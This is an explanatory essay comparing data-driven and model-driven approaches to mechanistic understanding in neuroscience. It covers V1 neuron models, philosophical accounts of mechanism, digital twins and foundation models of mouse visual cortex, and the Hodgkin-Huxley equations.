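# Data-driven and model-driven routes to mechanistic understanding of brains and machine learning models

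## What data-driven and model-driven research are, and what counts as a mechanism

Neuroscientists have two broad ways to study how a brain works. In data-driven research, they collect large amounts of data with few prior assumptions and use a flexible learning method to find structure in it. In model-driven research, they begin with a formal model, which is a set of equations or a program whose parts stand for parts or operations of the brain, and then run experiments to test its predictions. Neuroscientists disagree about whether large datasets can show how a neural system works or whether that takes a model stated in advance. Here, a neural system means a brain, a part of one, or an artificial neural network. The same dispute has arisen in machine learning. Engineers can record and change any number inside an artificial neural network, yet they still find it hard to explain why the network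 does what it does.

In March 2018, the neuroscientist David Poeppel moderated a public debate in Boston called "Big Data Versus Big Theory". The organisers asked whether colossal datasets would answer the field's questions or whether it needed more theory (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Watch the Debate*, 2018). Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist, held that a researcher with enough data has no need of a strict theory "that puts you in a corner". Eve Marder, who studies small invertebrate circuits, held that any account of a large network must eventually return to single cells, to see which biological mechanisms are consistent with it. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, thought that neuroscience and AI had both gone wrong by looking for one circuit that repeats everywhere, when brains need a broad range of elementary operations. Jack Gallant, who works on human brain imaging, called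 the debate silly. He argued that everyone needs both data and theory, and that the useful question is which is scarcer at the moment. He thought data was scarcer, writing in his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2018* (2018) that current measurements of the human brain are too coarse to develop or test rich theories.

The blogger Neurocritic (2018), in *Big Theory, Big Data, and Big Worries in Cognitive Neuroscience*, described the outcome as near agreement that the field needs both data and theory, and said the other speakers had mostly left Marder's objections unanswered. That agreement leaves open which should lead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, wrote that experiments yield theoretical insight only when researchers use them to test computational models of the brain. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are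 not useful as a framework*, took nearly the opposite view, that the problems brains solve are so hard that it often makes sense to look carefully at data before attempting a theory.

### Two models of one neuron

Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey images and records one neuron in its primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The experimenter wants to use each image to predict the neuron's firing rate, which is the number of electrical pulses, or "spikes", it produces per second.

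The older answer is the linear-nonlinear model. It multiplies the brightness x of each point in the image by a weight w, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function N, such as a threshold:

r = N(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here r is the firing rate and b is a constant. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives the same formula for a neuron that adds up the spike rates of the neurons feeding into it.

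Suppose an image has only three strips, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The weights are −1, 2 and −1, b is 0, and the threshold turns negative totals into 0. A bright bar on a dark background, (0, 1, 0), gives 2. A uniformly bright image, (1, 1, 1), gives 0. A dark bar on a bright background, (1, 0, 1), totals −2, which the threshold turns into 0. Anyone can see from the weights that the model describes a cell that detects bright bars.

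No choice of weights can reproduce a cell that responds to both bright and dark bars but ignores uniform images. Many V1 neurons, which physiologists call complex cells, behave roughly like this. The totals for the bright bar and the dark bar always add up to the same number as the totals for the all-bright and all-dark images, so if both uniform images stay below the threshold, the two bars cannot both rise above it. More recordings would not help, because the equation has the wrong form. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit has the weights −1, 2, −1 and another has the weights 1, −2, 1, each with its own threshold. A third unit adds their outputs, which gives 2 for either bar and 0 for either uniform image.

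A convolutional neural network extends this to many units in several layers. Each of its filters, a small grid of weights, slides across the image and applies the same weighted sum and threshold at every position, and the next layer does the same to the results. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's predictions match the recorded firing rates. The researchers then test the network on images not used in training.

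Such networks do predict neural responses more accurately. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, a team trained one on recordings from macaque V1 and found that it described a broad range of cells, whereas linear-nonlinear models could describe only "simple" cells, the kind in the bright-bar example. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, judged that after several decades of effort the best V1 models still predicted responses to natural images quite poorly. Linear-nonlinear models are also limited by having a single set of weights, so small changes at different points of an image always affect their output in the same proportions. In *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, the sensitivity of retinal cells to such changes depended on which image was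 on display, and a convolutional network could account for this dependence.

Both models depend on assumptions and data. Researchers have to fit the weights of a linear-nonlinear model to recordings too, and the network has assumptions built in. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *The Roles of Supervised Machine Learning in Systems Neuroscience*, point out that a convolutional network is built on the assumption that images have common local features, such as edges, and works well on images because of this. The two kinds of research are ends of a range, defined by how much the researcher fixes before seeing the data. Fixing a lot risks missing a real relationship. Glaser and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, y = mx + b, when the truth is y = cos x. The slope comes out as zero, although x determines y completely. They also describe work from the middle of the range,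 in which researchers train a network to find out how predictable a neuron is, then compare a simpler model's score with the network's.

Datasets reflect choices as well. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in the V1 of six mice while showing them tens of thousands of images. They recorded only excitatory neurons, showed 7.5 images a second, and analyzed only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to repeated images. These choices are sensible, but each limits what a learning method could find. Cao and Yamins argue that recording averaged spike rates already assumes that spike rates are what matters, and that the linear-nonlinear model makes the same assumption.

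### What counts as a mechanism

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave an influential definition of a mechanism as entities and their activities, organised so that they lead regularly from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the chemical synapse, where a neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and so change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the two cells must lie close together and the steps must come in order. If a scientist draws a mechanism as A → B → C but cannot name the activity behind one of the arrows, the explanation has a gap there.

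Working neuroscientists use the word "mechanism" less strictly. Ross and Bassett (2024) observe in *What are mechanisms?* that some reserve it for lower-level parts that interact at close range, such as the molecules in a firing neuron, while others extend it to networks that span the brain. Journals still ask for "mechanistic insights", and reviewers often disagree about whether a paper contains any. Only the broad use covers both brains and artificial networks, because an artificial network has parts, activities and organisation but no biochemistry.

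A model can reproduce what a mechanism does without describing the mechanism. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a mapping requirement to distinguish models that explain from those that don't. Under this requirement, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. For example, the two-layer model of the complex cell contains two intermediate units. These may correspond to two real cells upstream, or the complex cell may compute a single weighted sum itself and respond to its absolute value. Both arrangements give identical firing rates for every possible image, so we cannot tell from images and responses alone which one the animal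 has.

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes how-actually models, which match the real parts, from how-possibly models, which might or might not match them. He ranks both above models that only reproduce outputs from inputs, though these can predict very well. Ptolemy's system of circles gives the positions of the planets, and a model of a rooster's daily rhythm gives the time of sunrise, but nobody thinks either explains what it predicts.

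Craver wants more than prediction for a practical reason, which he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. An explanation must then let us answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if a given factor had been different. Explanations are better when they let us answer more of these questions and hold up under a wider range of interventions. For example, if the supposed upstream cell that detects dark bars exists, silencing it should make the complex cell stop responding to dark bars but keep responding to bright ones.

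Models of inputs and outputs can answer some what-if questions too. The experimenter chose the images, so showing one is an intervention. A network that correctly predicts the response to a new image has therefore captured a causal relation between image and firing, though it leaves out the steps in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same distinction for medicine, where a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works.

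Predictions are less reliable when they are based on data collected without any intervention. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that eases Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will ease. If the patient takes a painkiller, the prediction fails because the headache goes away but the Parkinson's symptoms are still relieved. The relation between dopamine and symptom relief still holds after the painkiller, which is a reason to call it causal.

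Some philosophers reject the mapping requirement. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate a mathematical model that neuroscientists use as an explanation. Other critics hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation by showing which details make no difference. This matters for artificial networks as models of the brain, because their units leave out almost everything about a real neuron. Cao and Yamins keep the requirement but relax the scale at which it applies, allowing an abstract mapping if the model keeps enough of the causal structure to run and reproduce the phenomenon. That seems better than dropping the requirement, because without some mapping it is hard to see how an explanation would differ from Ptolemy's circles.

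### Marr's three levels

People who argue about mechanisms are sometimes explaining different things. Marr (1982) separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The second level covers representation and algorithm. The register might represent numbers as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying as needed. The third level is the physical hardware. A child with a pencil and a machine with transistors may run the same algorithm on different hardware. For the complex cell, the computational level is detecting a bar whatever its contrast, the algorithm might be a sum of two thresholded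 totals, and the hardware is the cells and synapses.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled and gave most weight to the computational one. Pillow disagrees with both views. Marr's own theory-first programme for vision ran into dead ends, and learning algorithms trained on large datasets overtook it. Data-driven work also found things that no computational theory had anticipated, such as grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Pillow also doubts that algorithm and hardware are separate in biology, and finds the number three arbitrary, since Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*.

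Those are good reasons not to treat the levels as a recipe for doing research, but the levels are still useful for stating what a model is supposed to match. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* treats the computation as what needs explaining, and the algorithm, together with the parts of the brain that realise it, as the mechanism that explains it. On this view, a network could perform the same computation as the brain with a different algorithm and a different physical implementation.

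### Why a trained network can be a black box

A table of a neuron's firing rates for each image describes its responses. A model that also gets the rates right for new images predicts them. It explains them if it also correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a part of the mechanism. A person has mechanistic understanding when they know a mechanism well enough to say what will change when one of its parts changes, and why. Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to describe causal relations in its target and to be something people can manipulate in thought. The second property is intelligibility, or how easily a scientist can foresee a model's behaviour in outline without running it.

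A black box is a system whose outputs anyone can obtain but nobody understands how it produces them. A large artificial network is a black box even though its owner has every weight and could work through the arithmetic by hand, because the weights do not show which units work together, or on what. In the three-strip example, a person can read six weights and see the two bar detectors. With millions of weights, the effect of any one unit depends on what many others are doing, and often the only way to learn what the network will do with an image is to run it. Marr complained of computer programs with this same property.

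Switching units off does not solve the problem by itself. A network of 20 units has over a million subsets that an experimenter could silence, and each additional unit doubles that number. *Trading places* reports theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of units.

Anyone who uses a trained network as a model of V1 therefore has to ask both how the network arrives at its predictions and whether anything inside it corresponds to anything inside the animal. Even a complete answer to the first question would not answer the second. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal parts and computations by which a trained network produces its behaviour, addresses the first. The Transmitter piece quotes an early statement of its programme from 2020, in which Chris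 Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers treated individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious investigation. *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence* (2018) had already pointed out that machine learning researchers were having the same debate as neuroscientists about what an explanation should be.

### Three disputed questions

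Evidence can at least partly settle much of the disagreement, including whether better prediction requires giving up understanding. Large networks predict neural responses more accurately than the linear-nonlinear model, but their weights are not readable by a person, as the simpler model's were. If someone can find a small, readable model that predicts the same neurons equally well, then giving up readability was not necessary for that accuracy.

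A model that fits the data may still have the wrong mechanism. Recordings can be plentiful and varied and still leave more than one candidate, as the complex cell shows. Marder warned the Boston audience that different mechanisms produce the same changes in behaviour even in a network of five neurons. A mechanism is identifiable if the available data single it out from the others that could have produced them. Identifiability depends heavily on which data are available, and in particular on whether they include interventions on the parts.

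Researchers can test whether the standard analyses recover a known mechanism by applying them to an artefact, since the mechanism in a living brain is usually unknown. A 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor and found them inadequate. Marcus opened his talk in Boston with the paper for this reason, and Gallant replied that they should have called it "Neuroscience is Hard".

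## The case for letting large datasets lead

Neuroscientists who want large datasets to lead doubt that anyone can guess how a brain works. Someone has to think of a formal model before anyone can test it, and the right model may be too complicated to think of. In *The Roles of Machine Learning in Biomedical Science*, Kording, Benjamin and colleagues argue that people can consider only a small range of hypotheses. Someone looking at a complex dataset will correctly see some of its structure and miss much of the rest. They think intuition is especially unreliable when a system has many parts that interact nonlinearly.

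The complex cell is a small example of the difficulty. In a linear system, a scientist can change one input at a time, note each effect and add the effects up. In the three-strip example, however, the effect of the middle strip depends on the other two. Brightening it raises the complex cell's response from 0 to 2 when the outer strips are dark, but lowers it from 2 to 0 when they are bright. With thousands of inputs, and neurons that feed back onto one another, there are far too many combinations to reason through.

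Kording and colleagues conclude that any reasonably small set of principles may explain only a small part of the activity in such a system. Part of their evidence comes from predicting spikes. A generalised linear model, a close relative of the linear-nonlinear model, did considerably worse than neural networks and decision-tree methods, even though the neurons' activity depended on only a few recorded variables. The standard equation was therefore wrong for those neurons, though a different compact equation might still describe them correctly.

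Churchland and Sejnowski (2016), in *Blending computational and experimental neuroscience*, gave another reason to collect more data. They argued that neuroscience is short of data as well as theory at the level of networks of neurons, despite the common complaint that the field is rich in data and poor in theory. This shortage held theorists back because they had too little data to constrain their ideas. For fifty years, physiologists had mostly recorded one neuron at a time, which they compared to viewing a scene through a soda straw. They expected machine learning to find deep patterns in recordings of whole populations of neurons. They also warned against assuming that artificial networks had explained the brain, since those networks lacked motivation and any concern for their own survival.

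Letting data lead does not rule out theory. Alona Fyshe ended her talk at the Boston debate with "Let the data kill our little darlings", according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Neurocritic explained that Fyshe wanted theories flexible enough to adapt to data.

The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues that the "bitter lesson" applies to neural data. The phrase comes from the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that general methods which keep improving with more computing power tend to beat methods built on clever ideas about a particular problem. The essay argues that results from tightly controlled experiments rarely generalise, because nobody can control every relevant variable in a brain, so neuroscientists should pool their recordings and train very large models on them. It cites protein folding, where AI succeeded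 after traditional modelling had made little progress. The comparison is limited, because biologists wanted to know the shape of a folded protein, which is what the AI model outputs, while neuroscientists want to know how a brain produces its activity, which a prediction of that activity does not explain.

An accurate model can be a useful instrument even if nobody understands it. Andreas Tolias, who studies the mouse visual system at Stanford, argues this in Bai (2025), *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*. He says scientists could run many more experiments on an accurate model than on an animal, then test the most promising ones in a real brain. Researchers can run the model on millions of videos at any time, whereas a live mouse will watch for only about an hour per session and eventually dies.

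### A foundation model of the mouse visual cortex

A neural foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many brains to predict neural activity. Researchers call it a digital twin when they fit it to one animal and use it in place of experiments on that animal. Wang, Fahey and colleagues built such a model for the mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025).

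The recordings cover about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched video clips, including scenes from action films such as *Mad Max*. A microscope took six or seven images a second of a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Cameras followed the mouse's pupil, and a sensor measured how fast it ran. The central part of the model was trained on data from eight of these mice, with more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas.

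The network has four modules. The perspective module uses the position of the pupil and the geometry of the screen to work out what reached the mouse's retina. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of the animal's state. Both feed into the core, which applies convolutional filters that span time as well as space, and then recurrent layers, whose output depends partly on their own earlier state. The core produces 512 numbers, or features, for each location in the visual field. The readout module then assigns each neuron one location and calculates its response:

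r = exp(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b)

Here the h's are the core's features at that location and the w's are the neuron's own weights. This is the linear-nonlinear model again, with learned features in place of the brightness of each point and an exponential in place of the threshold. The network is hard to understand because of the core, which computes the features.

A neuron responds slightly differently each time the animal watches the same video, so even a perfect model could not match the recorded responses exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. For example, if that maximum is 0.8 and a model's correlation is 0.52, its score is 0.65.

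On recordings from an earlier study, Wang and colleagues' model scored 25 to 46 percent higher than the previous best model of its kind. Both models had the same training data, so the gain came from the design and the training method. Wang and colleagues still attribute their model's accuracy mainly to the size of the dataset, because removing individual components made little difference. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percent without the perspective module and by 2.8 percent without the modulation module.

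The team tested whether the core had captured something common to all mice by freezing it and fitting only the other three modules to new mice. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to pass a median score of 0.65 in every mouse, while the models with the frozen core needed less than 30 minutes.

The harder test used types of stimulus absent from training, including still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise patterns, fields of drifting dots and small patches of drifting stripes. The models with the frozen core did better than the single-mouse models on all of them. For the drifting stripes, they passed a median score of 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the single-mouse models needed more than an hour. The twins also reproduced standard measurements of individual cells. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest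 preference for a particular orientation of line or edge, the twin's preferred orientation differed from the one measured in the animal by a median of 4 degrees.

This is good evidence for Tolias's argument, but only for experiments that consist of showing the animal something. Researchers have also used twins to find the image that should excite a given neuron most, then confirmed the prediction in the living mouse. The twin can't predict the effects of changing the circuit itself, because in Wang and colleagues' design every modelled neuron reads from the shared core and none sends signals to another. Deleting a modelled neuron would leave the rest unchanged, whereas silencing a real one can change the activity of every cell it sends signals to.

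### Cell types and connections

Wang and colleagues found traces of anatomy in the model's weights, although its training data contained no anatomy. They used the MICrONS dataset, for which several teams recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then imaged the same cubic millimetre of cortex with an electron microscope. The teams used the images to reconstruct the shapes of about 60,000 excitatory neurons and some 500 million synapses.

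In a twin of this mouse, each neuron has its own list of 512 readout weights, which the team call its functional barcode. Using only the barcode, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (chance was 25 percent), and which of 11 anatomical cell types with 32 percent accuracy (chance was 9 percent). Cell types lie at different depths in the cortex, and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been picking up differences in noise. To check this, the team predicted cell type from depth alone and found that adding the barcodes significantly improved the prediction. The barcodes therefore carry information about cell type, but 32 percent accuracy is far too low to identify it reliably.

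Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the same twin to study connections between neurons. Earlier work, mostly within single layers of V1, had found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, a pattern known as like-to-like. Two neurons can respond similarly because they respond to the same features, such as a texture or movement, or to the same part of the visual field. The readout module describes these two properties with separate numbers, so Ding and colleagues could test which kind of similarity is associated with a connection.

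The team started from 148 neurons whose axons, the fibres that carry a cell's output, people had checked and extended by hand in the electron microscope images. These neurons formed synapses with 4,811 others that the project had also recorded. The team compared these partners with neurons whose branches came within 5 micrometres of one of the axons without forming a synapse, and with neurons in the same region that the axon never approached. This let them separate where an axon goes from which cells it connects to along the way. Within V1, an axon formed only about one synapse for every millimetre it ran alongside another cell's branches, which leaves plenty of room for selective connections.

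Axons ran for longer beside neurons that shared their preferred features, and beside neurons that responded to a nearby part of the visual field. But only shared features went with more synapses for a given length of shared path. A nearby position in the visual field made no difference to that number, except in V1, where it went with fewer synapses. Tolias told Bai that it was like picking friends for their tastes rather than for where they live. That comparison fits the synapses well, but location also matters for the paths of the axons.

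The effect is consistent but small. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.032 between how similarly two connected neurons respond and the size of the synapse between them. They also found the general like-to-like pattern when they used the mouse's recorded responses instead of the twin's predictions. But separating features from location depends on the twin, whose designers built that separation into the readout. The twin's location estimates correlated strongly with direct measurements in other mice, although they tended to lie closer to the centre of the screen.

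All the connections come from one mouse, so some results may reflect the particular patch of cortex sampled. Earlier studies had found that connected neurons in the upper layers of V1 prefer more similar orientations than unconnected ones. Ding and colleagues found that unconnected neurons in those layers were just as similar, and they think this is because the patch happened to contain many neurons with similar preferences.

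### Whether the wiring rule is a mechanism

In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, the wiring rule describes entities (neurons and synapses) and part of their organisation, but not their activities, meaning what the synapses do. The synapses might strengthen a neuron's response to its preferred feature, hold a response steady against noise, or merely be left over from the circuit's development. Each possibility implies a different result from cutting the like-to-like synapses, and the rule is not enough to determine which result to expect.

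It also does not show how the wiring came about. Ding and colleagues suggest that synapses grow stronger between neurons that are active together, which would fit their finding that similar neurons share more and larger synapses. They did not observe this process, because the electron microscope captured the tissue at a single moment after the animal's death.

They did try an intervention, but on an artificial network. They trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images, and training made its connections more like-to-like. Removing the like-to-like connections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing other connections of the same strength. So such connections can matter for a visual task, at least in a network trained to do one. It is still unknown whether they matter in the mouse, because nobody tested removing them there.

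The rule is therefore a useful regularity, because any proposed mechanism for this part of the cortex now has to produce it. It also counts against Peters' rule, an older idea that neurons connect wherever their branches happen to meet. Ding and colleagues designed their comparison to distinguish between the two. One of the best results from this data-driven programme thus came from testing a hypothesis stated in advance, on data that only a very large project could have collected.

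### What more data has bought

If neuroscientists follow the bitter lesson, they need to know whether larger datasets and larger networks keep improving predictions. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. Their model can take in any combination of video, the mouse's behaviour and the activity of some of its neurons, and predict neural activity or behaviour that it has not been given. They trained versions with 1 million to 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

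The scores below are correlations with single recordings. Willeke and colleagues did not correct them for the neurons' variability, so they look lower than Wang and colleagues' scores and are not comparable with them.

| What the model has to predict neural activity from | 5M parameters, 8 sessions | 5M parameters, 323 sessions | 80M parameters, 323 sessions | 300M parameters, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
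| Past activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Past activity and video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 256 other neurons and video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Larger networks helped up to about 80 million parameters and hardly at all after that. More data kept helping, so Willeke and colleagues conclude that data are now the bottleneck. In language models, by contrast, data have been so plentiful that most of the progress came from larger networks.

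This supports the call for more recordings, but the gains are modest. With the network held at 5 million parameters, forty times as many sessions raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.08. Willeke and colleagues hope that richer data will eventually bring a sudden jump in ability, as they say happened with language models, but this is an analogy, and their own curves rise smoothly. They also suspect that their videos were not varied enough. If so, more sessions of the same kind may help less than new kinds of experiment.

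OmniMouse can use some neurons to predict others, which Wang and colleagues' model could not do. These predictions do not show that one neuron influences another, because a third may drive both, and recordings without interventions do not rule that out. Willeke and colleagues acknowledge that large networks of this type are hard to interpret, and that this limits the biological insight they offer.

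### What digital twins represent internally

We would learn more about the brain from a digital twin if it had to process images as the brain does to predict accurately. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared the internal workings of eight digital twins of mouse V1. All eight were trained on the same recordings of three freely moving mice, with the same objective, and differed only in the visual encoder, the part that first processes each video frame.

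The researchers froze each twin and trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read information from its internal activity. One probe was trained to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had, another to detect whether a faint target was present, and a third to identify which way a field of dots was moving. A high score means that the activity contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

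Twins that predicted neural activity better tended to score higher on the probes. The correlation was 0.88 for the faint target, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though with only eight designs the motion correlation could be due to chance. Better predictors also spread their activity over more independent patterns, though none spread it as widely as the mouse's own V1. Training a network to predict neural activity therefore seems to make its internal activity more like the brain's.

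Networks that predict neurons about equally well can still process orientation differently. Two of the twins had prediction scores of 0.527 and 0.533 and were equally good at detecting the faint target, but a probe identified orientation correctly 78 percent of the time in one and 61 percent in the other. Anyone who used these twins to study how V1 handles orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which they picked, and could not use the prediction scores to decide which to trust. The orientation probe read from the visual encoder, while the other two measures came from a later recurrent layer, so the weaker twin may make orientation easier to read at that later stage. Even then, the two twins would process orientation at different stages. Inferring mechanisms from data is generally difficult when different models fit the data equally well.

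### Simulating the brain from its parts

Researchers can also use large datasets to assemble a simulation of the brain from detailed measurements of its parts, rather than training a network to reproduce what neurons do. The Blue Brain Project set out to build a biophysically realistic model of brain tissue this way. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Fairhall (2021) describes in *In Silico* as a billion-dollar effort centred on expanding Blue Brain and building shared computing and data services for neuroscience.

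The simulation work fell far short of simulating a whole brain. In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a small block of rat cortex. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, though it left a set of shared research services called EBRAINS.

A detailed simulation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a digital twin. Its parts are meant to correspond to real cells and their electrical properties, so a researcher can silence a simulated neuron and watch what happens to the others. But nothing in its construction ensures that the simulated tissue does anything useful, such as recognising an object. Fairhall warns that a detailed model without realistic connections may give little insight into brain function. She also sees a problem with wiring diagrams, because the same wiring can behave differently depending on the cells'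 properties and the chemicals acting on them. In her view, MICrONS answers some of the criticism of both approaches by recording neurons' activity before mapping their connections.

Fairhall's broader criticism is that most large data projects attract funding partly because their progress is easy to count, in neurons recorded or cubic millimetres mapped, although the number of questions they have answered is much harder to measure. They also have to fix their methods early so that all the data are comparable, which makes it difficult to change course when they find something interesting. Her example is the Allen Institute's MindScope project, which began in 2012 and aimed to explain how cells and their connections in the visual system give rise to perception. It produced the most complete catalogue of cortical cell types yet, a large public database of visual responses and hundreds of papers,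 but Fairhall judged that an explanation of perception was still lacking.

She wanted to keep large-scale data collection and proposed shared "brain observatories", where a central facility would train the animals and run the expensive recording equipment, while scientists elsewhere suggested experiments and interpreted the results. The facility would produce large, standardised datasets, but someone would need a question before any recording began.

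## The case for stating and testing a formal model

Supporters of model-driven research want researchers to start with a formal model, not just a question, before they record any data. The model should give a definite answer to the question, so that an experiment can show the answer to be wrong.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, gave an early version of their argument in a 1973 talk called "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win". *Plastic neuroscience* (Dumit, 2014) recounts that Newell had just listened to some of the best experimental psychologists of the day, and told them that half of him was content and the other half was "half-distressed and half-confused". He did not object to the individual experiments, but he complained that psychologists would find a phenomenon, ask an either-or question about it (do people search their memory one item at a time, or all at once?)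 and move on to the next, and that the answers never combined into an account of how the mind works. According to *Apophatic science*, Newell proposed to fix this by simulating increasingly realistic behaviour with models that bring together many kinds of evidence.

Neuroscientists have since made similar complaints about big data. In a 2017 article on the "industrialization" of neuroscience, Yves Frégnac, who studies the visual cortex, warned that big data is not knowledge. Eve Marder argued in 2015 that as datasets grow, scientists need more intuition about how to treat them.

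Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2021 that writing a model down forces researchers to examine intuitions they would otherwise not question. In their example, many people feel that two 12-inch pizzas must be more food than one 18-inch pizza. The formula for the area of a circle gives about 226 square inches for the pair and 254 for the single pizza. Anyone who still thinks the pair is more food has to say which assumption they reject, perhaps that all the pizzas are equally thick.

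A formal model also helps scientists choose their next experiment. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, give the example of a model of decision-making with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A scientist can work out how weaker inhibition should change the model's decisions, then weaken inhibition in an animal and compare. Any mismatch helps show where the model fails. Park and colleagues accept that a large black box might predict the same decisions more accurately, but they want such models to inform interpretable ones, not replace them. Even a wrong theory can help. *Remembrance of things perceived* points out that without a theory, researchers end up defining the job of the cerebellum as whatever people without a cerebellum cannot do.

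### Behaviour first

In their 2017 article *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, John Krakauer, David Poeppel (who moderated the Boston debate) and colleagues argued that scientists should usually identify the component processes of a behaviour through careful behavioural experiments before they look for the neurons behind it. Interventions on neurons then test which cells cause those processes.

Suppose an experimenter silences some neurons in a fly, and the fly no longer walks in a straight line. This shows that the neurons matter for walking straight, but the fly may have lost its sense of direction, forgotten where it was going or become unable to steer its legs. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs behavioural tests whose results would differ between the three cases. Designing such tests requires some idea of the processes involved in walking straight.

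Other researchers prefer to alternate between modelling and measurement. *Computational neuroethology*, an editorial from September 2026, recommends using natural behaviour to constrain a model and then using the model's predictions to choose new measurements. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it and whether an explanation has to include the body.

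Behaviour can't always come first. The most celebrated model in neuroscience concerns a single nerve fibre, which has no behaviour to analyse.

### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

A neuron at rest is electrically negative on the inside. During a spike, the voltage across its membrane swings upwards and back within a few milliseconds, and the swing travels along the fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, explained this with an equation for the current I through each square centimetre of membrane:

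I = C·dV/dt + GK·n⁴·(V − VK) + GNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + GL·(V − VL)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor of capacity C. The next two are the currents carried by potassium and sodium ions, and the last is a small leak of chloride and other ions. Each ion has a voltage at which its net flow stops (VK, VNa or VL), and its current grows with the distance from that voltage. GK and GNa are the greatest conductances the membrane can offer to potassium and sodium. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of that conductance is available. Each follows an equation of the same form:

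dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured charged particles in the membrane, with n the fraction of them in a position that lets potassium through. Potassium can cross only where four particles are in position at the same spot, which happens with probability n⁴. In one fibre, a large upward step in voltage raised n from 0.315 at rest to 0.961. Because of the fourth power, this roughly threefold rise in n increased the potassium conductance about 86-fold. Sodium can cross only where three particles are in position (m³) and no blocking particle is in the way (h). A rise in voltage moves the three particles into position quickly and the blocking particle more slowly, so sodium rushes in and then stops.

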